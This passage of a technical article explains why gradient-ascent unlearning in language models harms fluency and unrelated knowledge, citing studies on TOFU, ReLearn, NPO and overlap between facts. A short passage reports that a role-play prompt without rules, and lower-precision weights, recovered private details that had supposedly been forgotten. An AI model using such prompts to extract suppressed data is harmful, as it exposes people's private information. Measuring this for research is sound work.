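If the model passes close to the target during training, one could stop training at that point. In some simplified networks, researchers can calculate how far to go. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks whose weights are approximately a weighted sum of the training examples. The weight on each example measures its contribution, so an ascent step of matching size subtracts roughly what the example added. Gradient ascent works in these networks because the right step size is known, but there is no such number for a fact in a large language model, where the fact may have appeared in hundreds of training documents.

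Researchers choose when to stop by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied from case to case, and they could not identify a pattern. On the 5 and 10 percent tasks, no stopping point was good, because even at the best one the model was clearly distinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set. The best stopping point could be identified only because TOFU supplies a retrained model for comparison. A developer removing real facts doesn't have one, and Yao and colleagues found that the loss on the forget set is a poor substitute.

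Checks also have to be frequent. In the MUSE test on BBC articles, the whole collapse happened within one pass, so a check after each pass came too late.

A large forget set adds another difficulty because its facts disappear at different times. Suppose the model gives one fact a probability of 0.99 and another 0.7, and each has a single rival answer. With a step size of one, acting directly on the logits, the weaker fact falls to 0.5, where the model no longer prefers either answer, after about one step. The stronger fact needs about 50 steps, because its gradient starts at only 0.01. By then the loss on the weaker fact has reached roughly 100, a probability of around 10⁻⁴³. Stopping training on both facts at the same step either leaves the stronger one in place or drives the weaker one far below 0.5. Adam does not remove this difference, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch,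 and the facts already forgotten contribute most to that gradient.

Real facts share weights, so they will not separate this cleanly. Still, a collection of 40,000 facts surely contains both well-known and barely known ones, and training has to stop at the same point for all of them. A developer could drop each fact from training as soon as the model stops giving it as an answer, which amounts to changing the loss.

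According to Garg and colleagues, the published TOFU scores for gradient ascent come from runs that researchers stopped early, keeping the best version of the model. Even so, in the scores Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5, using gradient ascent to unlearn 10 percent of TOFU's fictional authors reduced model utility from 0.52 to 0.00.

### What a retain loss can and cannot do

The usual remedy is to add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set. In the same figures for Phi-1.5, this raised model utility to 0.36. The recovery is only partial, for a reason that can be seen from the derivative.

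At the start of training, the gradient of the retain loss is close to zero because the model already predicts the retain set about as well as it can. This gradient grows only once the model has begun to get worse on that text. Meanwhile, the gradient of the reversed loss on the forget set keeps a strength close to 1, however little of the facts is left. Training can converge only where the two gradients cancel, which requires the retain gradient to be nonzero, so the model must have moved away from its best fit to the retained text. A greater weight on the retain loss reduces this damage but also weakens the forgetting.

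The balance is not guaranteed to exist. Yin and colleagues point out that the two forces could meet at an arbitrarily small probability for the forgotten answers unless the pull eventually overcomes the push. They could not derive that it does. In their experiments with a retain loss, Llama-3 models with one and three billion weights settled at a point where they kept much of their ability, but the eight-billion-weight model collapsed. Its model utility was 0.001, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for the twelve other methods they tested on that size.

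Whether ascent on the forget set overpowers descent on the retain set also depends on how much the two sets have in common. According to *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), this happens near the model's trained state when the interaction between the sets is strong enough relative to stabilizing factors such as batch size. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same combination of ascent and descent in logistic regression. When the forget and retain data were correlated, training moved the model steadily away from the retrained model and could leave it further away than it started.

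Even if training reaches a stable balance between the retain and forget losses, the resulting model is not the one that retraining without the forget set would produce. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) writes the combined objective as the loss on the retain set minus a multiple ρ of the loss on the forget set. This objective matches retraining only at ρ = 0, when there is no ascent, because retraining does not reward wrong answers on the forget set.

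## How lowering the probability of target words damages fluency

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible next tokens add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. The reversed loss specifies only which token to lower. Which tokens gain depends on the probabilities the model already gave them and on how the weights change.

### Where the probability goes

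In the Gobbo example, most of the probability taken from "Toorak" goes to "Melbourne". If training pushed the probability of "Toorak" to zero and left the other two logits unchanged, "Melbourne" would have a probability of 0.88 and "London" 0.12, so "Melbourne" would be more probable than "Toorak" ever was. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, would fall by about half, from 0.71 to 0.37. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) object that the reversed loss lowers the target's probability without making the model less certain, because the probability may move to a close synonym.

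In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked where probability goes when a one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 is trained to forget 10 percent of the invented authors in TOFU. They sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the answer being removed. The most probable fifth were the closest. During gradient ascent, these likely alternatives first gained probability, which Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect, and later their probability collapsed too. With NPO, the gain lasted. When asked which language one invented author writes in, the NPO model gave a shorter sentence than the original that still contained the answer, English.

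### The probability seesaw

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this process a "probability seesaw". They trained models on private details of invented people, then compared the models' five most likely next tokens before and after removing some of those details.

Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat had several likely candidates for the next token. According to one account, the reverse loss first lowers the probability of the top candidate, and the next one takes its place. The replacement may be just as sensitive, since it was the second most likely token for the same private detail. As training continues, its probability falls too, and the probability ends up on random tokens. Gemma-2-2b-it, a smaller model from Google, initially put nearly all its probability on a single token. It had no strong second candidate, so as soon as that token's probability fell, the probability spread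 thinly over random tokens.

The evidence for the two steps in Llama-2 is indirect. Xu and colleagues saw the second choice move up in a model trained with NPO, and saw random tokens in a different model trained with gradient ascent. These are the end points of two separate runs and may not be successive stages of one process. The curves from Li and colleagues support the two-step sequence because they follow a single run of gradient ascent, in which the likely alternatives first rose and then fell.

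The derivative of the reverse loss raises the runner-up's probability, and in the Gobbo example "Melbourne" climbs to near certainty and stays there. In a real model the runner-up falls, probably for two reasons. First, another fact in the forget set may have "Melbourne" as its answer, so training on that fact lowers the word's probability while training on Gobbo raises it. With tens of thousands of facts, many plausible place names will be the answer to some question. Second, the updates change the internal state from which the model computes every logit, so the probabilities of tokens that were never a target can also rise or fall.

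Xu and colleagues also decoded the model's internal state at each layer into words, using a prompt about one man's mailing address. In the original model, general words such as "address" and "location" appeared alongside a fragment of the answer. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, but only "at" appeared after that. The NPO model apparently still encoded the question's topic but lost it in the later layers, which determine the next word.

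### Training against grammar

One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The answer has 22 words, and the first 19 repeat the question as a statement. Only the last three, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", contain the fact to be removed, but training with a reversed loss on the whole answer lowers the probability of all 22 words.

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) calls words such as "the" and "of" structural, because the model would produce them whether or not it had seen the forget set. Successful unlearning is judged against a model retrained without that set, which would also write these words, so making them less likely moves the model away from that standard. It also harms other sentences that need them.

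At the start of training, the reversed loss gives each structural word only a small push. If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.99 after "The full name", the loss pushes the logit for "of" down with a strength of 0.01. But the phrasing around a name appears in many answers, while the name itself appears in a few, so the small pushes on the phrasing add up. Each push also gets stronger as the probability of the phrasing falls.

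Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, measured this effect in Llama-2-7b-chat as it unlearned ten of TOFU's fictional authors. They divided each answer into template words, the phrasing that many answers share, and keywords, here the author's name. They then divided the average loss on the template words by the average loss on the keywords. A ratio of 1 would mean unlearning suppressed both equally. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the phrasing faster than the names.

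They checked this by giving the model the answer's opening words, up to and including "is". The model could hardly produce that opening by itself any more, but when given it, the model completed the "forgotten" name about 90 percent of the time. The test covered only ten authors, but the gap is large. Much of the apparent forgetting was the model's inability to begin the sentence.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set so that they no longer shared one pattern. With the reworded questions, the ratio settled near 1, and supplying the opening words stopped working after the first few dozen steps. The model's average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions. Both models were supposed to lose the same facts, so the difference in damage comes from the training text. Shorter training may explain part of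 the benefit, because the reworded set needed fewer steps to remove the names.

### Limiting the loss to chosen words

One remedy is to reverse the loss only on the words that carry the fact, as Zhou, Zytko and colleagues argued in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (June 2025). They divide each answer into unwanted and general words, either by asking GPT-4 or by hiding one word at a time from a small language model. If the small model can predict the hidden word, they count that word as general.

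Applying NPO only to the unwanted words helped less than hoped. Removing 5 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU with NPO on every word lowered model utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of 86 percent. With NPO on only the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74 percent. The loss on the general words rose even though the training did not target them.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of this damage to softmax. Training can make "Toorak" unlikely by lowering its logit or by raising another word's. If the logit of "Melbourne" goes from 4 to 8 and that of "Toorak" stays at 5, the probability of "Toorak" drops from 0.71 to 0.05. The loss on the chosen word depends only on that word's probability, so training can take either route, and the second distorts the scores of words that the researchers meant to leave alone. When they added ordinary training on the general words, the loss on those words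 stayed low and utility fell much more slowly. This fits the results for SeUL, which reverses the loss only on the answer and still ruined GPT-2 XL when used to remove 26,896 facts.

Choosing which words to target is also difficult. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares the predictions of two assistant models, one trained on the forget set and one not, and selects the tokens where they disagree. It then reverses the loss on runs of five tokens around each selected one, so the reversed loss also applies to some grammatical words. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, tested simpler rules against hand-marked TOFU answers. Rules that put the most weight on words the model was confident about did no better than chance, because the most predictable words are mostly grammar. Weighting each position by its entropy worked best of the rules tested,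 since a model usually has several candidates when the next word is a name but only one when it is "the".

Scaling the push against each word by that word's probability is a natural way to stop the divergence described in the previous section, because the push fades as the word becomes unlikely. But this scaling also directs early training mostly at grammar.

Better selection of tokens helps. Yüce and colleagues found that supplying the true labels substantially improved the balance between forgetting and retention. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) argues that only a few tokens carry a useful signal for forgetting and that the rest mainly add noise to the update, though its analysis assumes this division instead of deriving it.

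Suppressing words can damage fluency even when a method selects them perfectly, because a model chooses each word based on those it has already written. One odd choice early in an answer therefore affects everything after it. Koh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Zhai and colleagues use the same effect by suppressing only the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, which they find is enough to steer the model away from the rest.

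### The ReLearn tests

Xu and colleagues replaced the reversed loss with ordinary training on vague answers. For each question in the forget set, their method, ReLearn, has a language model write several versions of the question, some with added context or spelling mistakes. The model then writes a relevant but vague answer to each and checks that the answer reveals nothing private. Training on these pairs, mixed with general questions and a retain loss, raises the probability of the vague answers. Because probabilities add up to one, this lowers the probability of the private answers. Unlike a reversed loss, this training specifies where that probability should go.

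They compared this with gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7b-chat, using questions about the private details of invented people. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the answers from 1 to 5. A fact counts as forgotten if the answer lacks most of its key details or contradicts it, and as retained if the answer includes enough of those details and doesn't contradict them. Gradient ascent and NPO both used ordinary training on the retain set as a retain loss.

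| | Original model | Gradient ascent | NPO | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, forgotten questions | 4.90 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 4.94 |
| Fluency, retained questions | 4.99 | 1.39 | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Share of facts forgotten | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Share of facts retained | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity, forgotten questions | 8.60 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 13.23 |
| Perplexity, retained questions | 7.46 | 27.61 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

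Even with the retain loss, gradient ascent made the model's answers almost unreadable, including on questions it was supposed to keep answering. In a variant that updates only the weights most involved in the forget set, the model was asked how fans could contact Priya Gupta, an invented writer, and repeated the word "at" 128 times, stopping only at the test's length limit. Its answer to a retained question about a novelist's awards began "Besides the at at the Venice Lux". Results were similar on TOFU, where gradient ascent scored 1.03 for fluency on forgotten questions and 2.05 on retained ones.

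ReLearn kept the model fluent, but it removed fewer facts and lost about a quarter of the facts it should have kept. Writing the new training text also takes time and money. Xu and colleagues name this as an obstacle at larger scale, although the text cost only about 42 cents for each of their two small datasets. When they applied ReLearn to a model already damaged by NPO, retention improved but stayed below that of a model trained with ReLearn alone.

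A model that produced gibberish could still hold the private detail. Asked to complete a sentence about where an invented man, Sven Eriksson, lives, the model again repeated "at", but it gave his full street address after the researchers stored its weights in a slightly less precise number format. Across the whole test, this change reduced the share of forgotten facts by 9.7 percent for gradient ascent and 18.2 percent for NPO, while ReLearn's share rose slightly. A prompt telling the model to play a character without rules reduced the share by 5.0 percent for gradient ascent and 9.1 percent for NPO, and raised it by 6.9 percent for ReLearn.

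### Why repeated words score well

On the forgotten questions, gradient ascent's answers have the lowest perplexity in the table, 1.33 compared with 8.60 for the original model. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better answers.

Damaged models do badly when researchers compute perplexity in the usual way, on text that people wrote. Xu and colleagues show the effect of computing it on the model's own answers instead. The score then reflects only how predictable each word is given the words before it. After a dozen repetitions of "at", another "at" is easy to predict. The Priya Gupta answer had a perplexity of 1.22, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.82 per token. The original answer had a perplexity of 7.43 because it included an email address and a street address, which are hard to guess.

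Perplexity can also overstate the damage to fluency. On TOFU, the NPO model's answers to retained questions had an average perplexity above 100 million, yet GPT-4o rated their fluency 3.80. A few answers with extremely improbable words could produce such an average.

Xu and colleagues therefore combine perplexity with two measures of vocabulary that earlier researchers had used to study the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. One of them, Brunet's index, is N raised to the power V^(−0.165), where N is the number of words in a text and V the number of different words. Lower values mean a richer vocabulary, so repetitive text scores badly on the index even when its perplexity is good. The 128 repetitions of "at" have V = 1 and score 128, while the original answer scores about 8.

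Scores for forgetting have the same weakness. In an example from Li and colleagues, a gradient-ascent model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always". This answer scored 0.00, the best possible result, on all three of their forgetting measures because it contained no information, including the information the model was supposed to forget.

### Why MMLU and GSM8K barely moved

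Xu and colleagues also ran the variant that wrote the "at" answers on two general tests. Its score fell from 45.2 to 44.2 percent on MMLU and from 19.0 to 18.6 percent on GSM8K. Three volunteers read its answers to the questions about invented people and rated their fluency at 1.02 out of 5.

The format of MMLU may partly explain why a model can score well on it after losing fluency. Researchers usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters, so the model never has to write a sentence. Suppose a damaged model gives "at" a probability of 0.95 and the four letters probabilities of 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The model would usually write "at" if it were generating text, but it still gets the question right if the letter with a probability of 0.03 is the correct answer.

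That cannot explain GSM8K, where the model has to produce its own answer, normally after writing out the steps. The model must still have been able to write when given school maths problems. More likely, the damage depends on the prompt. The forgotten and retained questions were both short, similarly worded requests for personal details about invented people, and gradient ascent trained the model against answering that kind of request. A maths problem looks quite different. Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning mainly suppresses shared phrasing also suggests this, as does Xu and colleagues' analysis of the connections inside the model. They found that gradient ascent and NPO had strengthened some connections tied to particular question patterns, while ReLearn had weakened connections tied to the sensitive names.

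A test of open-ended writing on unrelated subjects would show how far the loss of fluency reaches. MMLU and GSM8K do not measure this, and a developer who relied on them alone would have concluded that gradient ascent lowered this model's performance by about one percentage point. With more training, the damage can spread to other kinds of prompt. In *FIT to Forget*, gradient ascent without a retain loss reduced the GSM8K score to zero after 300 successive requests.

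## How damage spreads to facts and skills that were not targeted

Reversing the loss on one answer makes the model worse at other sentences with the same phrasing. It also damages the model's knowledge of unrelated subjects, because different facts share weights.

### Many facts use the same weights

An MLP layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights W. One training step on one token changes W by the outer product of the token's input vector a and a vector g that describes how the layer's output should change. When some other text later produces the input b, the layer's output shifts by g multiplied by the dot product a·b, so the output is unchanged only if b is at right angles to a. In GPT-2 XL these inputs have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of them can all be at right angles to each other, far fewer than the 26,896 facts that Wang and colleagues removed from that model.

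In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) computed the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in a one-billion-weight Llama-3.2, and compared its direction with the directions of the changes for other statements. On a scale where 100 percent means an identical direction, the similarity was 84 percent for other capitals, about 50 percent for the same fact in German or Spanish, and still 7 to 10 percent for unrelated facts like "water contains hydrogen".

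In a version of Llama with eight billion weights, researchers found the 50 directions in which the inputs to one MLP layer varied most on text about hazardous biology. These directions also accounted for 36 percent of the variation on harmless biology text. In a smaller Llama model, some of the strongest directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", and others to "the" and "a". Updating the weights along such directions therefore affects the model's general knowledge of virology and, to some extent, its English.

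Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give a formula for the damage from one small step of gradient ascent. The loss on any other data rises by roughly

η ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

where η is the learning rate, g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_D is the gradient on the other data, and the brackets stand for the inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the other data suffers.

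Trying to remove facts a model never learned can damage its knowledge of other facts. Kim and colleagues trained a model on some of the questions about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent. When the forget set held only questions the model had learned, its average probability for the right answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658. When they added an equal number of questions it had never seen, the probability fell to 0.412. The wording of its answers got only slightly worse with the added questions, so the extra harm was mostly a loss of confidence. A possible reason, based on the derivative of the loss, is that gradient ascent pushes hardest against answers that are already improbable, and an unlearned fact starts out improbable. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing only facts that each model could already state, but a person who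 asks for their data to be erased has no way to check whether the model learned it.

To test whether overlap between a model's internal states for different subjects causes the damage, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) deliberately varied that overlap in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on the English Wikipedia. They let biology articles update only a small group of weights in each layer (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units) for a share of the training that ranged from none to all across the six models. The longer this restriction lasted, the further the model's internal states for biology moved from those for other subjects.

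They then unlearned biology from all six models with the same data and the same three methods. At an equal amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retain set as the ordinary model, both with a weighted form of gradient ascent and with RMU, which scrambles internal representations. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that overlap causes some of the harm, because each comparison used the same facts and the same unlearning method.

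### Why the number of facts matters

A simplified example shows how a small overlap could become a large problem. Suppose the update for each fact has two parts. One has size 0.1 and points in a direction shared by all facts. The other has size 1 and is at right angles to the shared direction and to every other fact's own part. Over N facts, the shared parts add up to 0.1N. The other parts are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem their sum has size √N.

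The last two columns of the table show how much the loss rises for a fact in the forget set and for a fact outside it that has the same shared part. The values come from applying Kim and colleagues' formula to these made-up updates, with a learning rate of 1.

| Facts removed | Shared part | Independent part | Effect on a targeted fact | Effect on an untargeted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
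| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,212 | 121 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 26,896 | 2,690 | 164 | 270 | 269 |

With 40 facts, the update mostly affects the facts it targets. At 100 facts, the part of the update shared by all facts is as large as the part specific to individual facts. At 26,896, the number Wang and colleagues removed from GPT-2 XL, the shared part is 16 times as large, and the update harms a fact outside the forget set almost exactly as much as a fact inside it. The part specific to each fact still contributes only 1 to its forgetting, so nearly all the forgetting comes from damage to what the facts have in common.

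An overlap of 0.1 may be too low. It would give the updates for two facts a similarity of about 1 percent, but Sondej and colleagues measured 7 to 10 percent between unrelated facts. That would correspond to an overlap of about 0.3, and the shared part of the updates would then overtake the independent part after about 11 facts.

The idealisation leaves out several complications. Updates for real facts don't all share one direction. Those for capitals overlap heavily with each other and weakly with those for chemistry, and some cancel, as when one fact raises "Melbourne" and another lowers it. The size of each update also changes during training, and Adam rescales the steps, so the distance a model moves depends on the number of steps as well as the number of facts. A retained fact that the model knows very well has a gradient close to zero, so harm to it begins slowly and speeds up later.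 A retain loss counteracts the shared part of the updates in particular, since that part harms retained text. The numbers are lengths and first-order estimates, and they can't be converted into test scores. A developer would also stop long before the loss had risen by 270.

It gives a reason to expect that removing many facts at once differs in kind from removing a few. It also fits SeUL's results on GPT-2 XL, although the longer training on the largest collection would have done harm anyway.

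### What a retrained model would still get right

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that gradient ascent has the wrong aim whenever the forget set resembles the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set would still do well on items in that set that it could infer from the remaining data, so making the unlearned model fail on them moves it further from the retrained one.

For a forget set chosen at random from the training data, they prove a bound. Let F be the number of items in the forget set. The probability that the retrained model's accuracy on those items differs from its accuracy on new data by ε or more is at most

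2 exp(−2Fε²)

With 1,000 items and a gap of 0.05, the bound is 2 exp(−5), or about 0.013. If the retrained model gets 90 percent of new items right, it will almost certainly get between 85 and 95 percent of the forgotten ones right. A model that gets none of them right is therefore far from the retrained model. The bound tightens quickly as the forget set grows, but for 40 items it exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing.

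How much this matters for a fact depends on whether a model could guess it. The bound compares the forgotten items with new items of the same kind, and for a private address the retrained model would fail on both. But one of the facts Wang and colleagues removed was that Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes Portuguese. A model that had never read about him would probably guess that from his name, so a model that cannot say "Portuguese" has lost something that retraining would have left in place. Lists of facts are not random samples of the training data, though, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

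The second part of the argument concerns the combination of ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues work it out for a form of logistic regression in which the examples fall into separate groups, each with its own weight, and all examples in a group pull that weight the same way. The weight that training settles on depends on the group's share of the data:

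- Original model: W(share of all the data / λ)
- Retrained model: W(share of the retain set / λ)
- Ascent and descent: W((share of the retain set − share of the forget set) / λ)

Here λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, and W is the Lambert function, which rises as its input rises.

In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 are to be forgotten, and one group has 450 examples in the retain set and 25 in the forget set. With λ = 0.01, the group's original weight is 2.82. Retraining raises it to 2.86, because the group makes up 47.5 percent of all the data but 50 percent of what remains. Ascent and descent lower it to 2.36. The two procedures move the weight in opposite directions from the start, so wherever ascent and descent stop, the weight is further from its retrained value than if the model had been left alone.

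If 50 of the forget examples came from the group, retraining would leave the weight unchanged, while ascent and descent would cancel exactly and bring it to zero. This happens because ascent gives the forget set the same total influence as the retain set, however small the forget set is, so each example in a smaller forget set counts for more.

Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example in which a two-weight network classifies 14 points, two of which are to be forgotten. Retraining without those two would keep the original boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. Ascent and descent tended to produce a different boundary that classifies only 10 correctly. Because that boundary is a local optimum, ordinary training from there does not recover the original one.

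In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) study linear regression with one forgotten example. They prove that the extra error on a retained example, compared with a retrained model, grows with the square of the overlap between the two examples' features, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Ignoring that term, a retained example with half the overlap has a quarter of the extra error.

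They also studied a method that trains on random labels for the forget set. Adding training on the whole retain set made the predictions match a retrained model's again on the retained examples, but not on new examples that overlapped with the forgotten ones. If the same holds for language models, a retain set protects the facts it contains better than it protects related facts, and a developer who checks only the retained facts would miss part of the harm.

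### Tests on image classifiers

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. For each method, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, across many learning rates and training lengths. Most runs either did nothing or broke the model.

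There were exceptions. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs of gradient ascent came close to the retrained models, but a developer would have had to know the right learning rate and stopping time in advance. For one forget set of 0.2 percent of the data, some runs with descent succeeded without breaking the model, using around a quarter of the computation needed for retraining. No run showed any sign of unlearning the images with the most influence on the model.

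The classifiers are a favourable case for the argument, because a classifier retrained without a particular photograph of a lorry has still seen thousands of other lorries and will label it correctly. Many facts have no such near-copies, and for those, lowering the model's success is right, at least at first. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe the simplicity of their models as a key limitation of the theory. The part about overlap should still apply to language models, which have plenty of it. One of the language-model experiments described below also shows runs doing either nothing or too much.

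### How far the damage reaches in language models

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how this damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters by similarity and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, 100 sets in all. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They then measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters.

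For every combination of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set of 50 targeted passages, smaller on other text about the same subject and smallest on distant subjects. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same subject and 2.4 on distant subjects. Average loss rose by about 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the increase on distant subjects was more than half as large as the increase on the forget set.

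NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set far less, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.65, but they also caused less forgetting. The order of the three distances was the same. The gradient ascent runs had no retain loss, so their figures show how damage spreads when nothing in training limits it.

Perplexity can overstate harm, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested the Llama models on them after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, from 61 to 52 percent, by 3.6 points on the same subject and by 2.9 points on distant subjects. In this test, the damage beyond the forget set was small and nearly uniform.

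Other measurements also link harm to closeness to the forgotten facts. In *GONE* (2026), after unlearning, models gave a probability about 10 percent lower to the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones than to the least similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the answers to retained questions changed most where the model's internal states were closest to those for the forget set. However, facts about the same subject are not necessarily close in the model. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the model had learned ten facts about each author and unlearned five, its probability for the other five fell to 0.62, hardly lower than the 0.66 for facts about other authors. All TOFU questions look much alike, which may matter more than which author they are about.

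Overlap also matters within the forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they were connected to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily. After gradient ascent with a penalty on changed probabilities, they were least likely to retain those facts. The proposed explanation is that the updates for many forget facts repeatedly change the same weights, so the changes accumulate as in the idealisation above.

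### Predicting the damage beforehand

If overlap determines the damage, we should be able to estimate the damage before unlearning anything. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict how much of the rise in loss would spread from a given forget set to a given set of other passages. The models used 80 features, mostly properties of the texts such as their length, their variety and the similarity between the two sets. The most informative feature was the distance between the average positions of the two sets in a space that represents the meaning of texts. Damage was smaller when the sets were farther apart. Long and homogeneous forget sets did more damage.

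For subjects left out of the training data, the best of three predictors explained 82 percent of the variation for gradient ascent on Llama and 87 percent on Qwen. Results for UNDIAL were similar. For NPO, the best predictor explained 82 percent on Llama but only 53 percent on Qwen. On a tenth subject, which was held back entirely, the best predictors explained 58 to 89 percent. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three predictors explained between 26 and 75 percent on that subject, so the choice of predictor matters.

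The predictor's main proposed use is to rank unlearning requests by risk, but the paper's results for this are inconsistent. It reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. A control experiment on Llama with the same kind of test gives 0.54 and 0.59. Even the lower correlations would help a developer decide which forget sets to inspect first. However, the predictor has to learn from completed unlearning runs on the same model with the same method, so developers would have to process the first few dozen requests without it. The forget sets also held 50 passages each, and nobody has shown that such predictions hold for tens of thousands of facts.

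### Popular and rare facts

Some facts appear in thousands of documents and others in one or two, which might affect how much harm removing them does. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) took 11,600 question-answer pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranked them by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on all the pairs so that it knew nearly every answer, then removed either the 1,160 least popular or the 1,160 most popular. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 1 means complete overlap.

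| | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with retain loss | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts removed: those facts | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Rare facts removed: retained facts | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Popular facts removed: those facts | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Popular facts removed: retained facts | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Removing popular facts with gradient ascent lowered the model's score on the retained facts by more than half, while removing rare facts lowered it by about an eighth. The score fell further on retained facts that shared a subject with the removed ones, to 0.32 after popular facts were removed and 0.84 after rare ones were. Scores on general tests fell only slightly. Removing popular facts lowered MMLU from 67.0 to 65.9 percent and HellaSwag from 78.8 to 74.9 percent.

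Part of the difference arises because the same training removed far more of the popular facts, so it is fairer to compare the harm with the forgetting achieved. For each point lost on the forget set, gradient ascent lowered the score on retained facts by 0.36 points when the targets were rare and 0.72 when they were popular, so removing popular facts still did about twice as much harm. RMU, which removed less than gradient ascent and did heavy damage in both cases, lowered it by about 1.5 points for rare facts and 3.3 for popular ones. NPO lowered it by about a quarter of a point in both cases. On this measure, the effect of popularity therefore depends on the method.

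Borisiuk and colleagues also found that the results depended sharply on the learning rate. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1,750 rare facts at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model still scored 0.94 on those facts. At 0.00002, it scored 0.02 on them and 0.04 on the facts it was meant to retain. At 0.00003, the rate used for the table, it scored zero on both rare and popular facts.

The results were different on a second model, Gemma 7B. Gradient ascent on popular facts barely lowered the score on those facts (0.91 to 0.85) and did not harm the retained ones, while removing rare facts lowered the retained score from 0.50 to 0.40. The comparison on Llama also has a flaw. Before the extra training, the model scored 0.54 on the most popular 15 percent of the questions and 0.05 on the rarest, so it had learned many of the popular facts in pretraining but most of the rare ones only days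 or hours before they were removed. The results may therefore reflect how the model learned the facts as much as how popular the facts are.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some of them ten times as often as others. They then tried to make the models forget people's employers by reversing the loss on questions about them. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20 percent for both groups. When the models completed biographies instead, they still gave the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the people they had seen frequently. The unlearning also lowered accuracy on questions about other people by 25 percent, but lowered biography completion for them by only 10 percent, so the damage was mainly to answering questions, the format used for unlearning.

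This controlled test supports the claim that frequent facts are harder to remove, but it does not show that removing them does more harm elsewhere. The evidence for that comes mainly from gradient ascent and RMU in one model. Whether it is true matters for large removals because a list of facts that a model already knows, such as those Wang and colleagues used, probably over-represents popular facts.

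## What happens to reasoning

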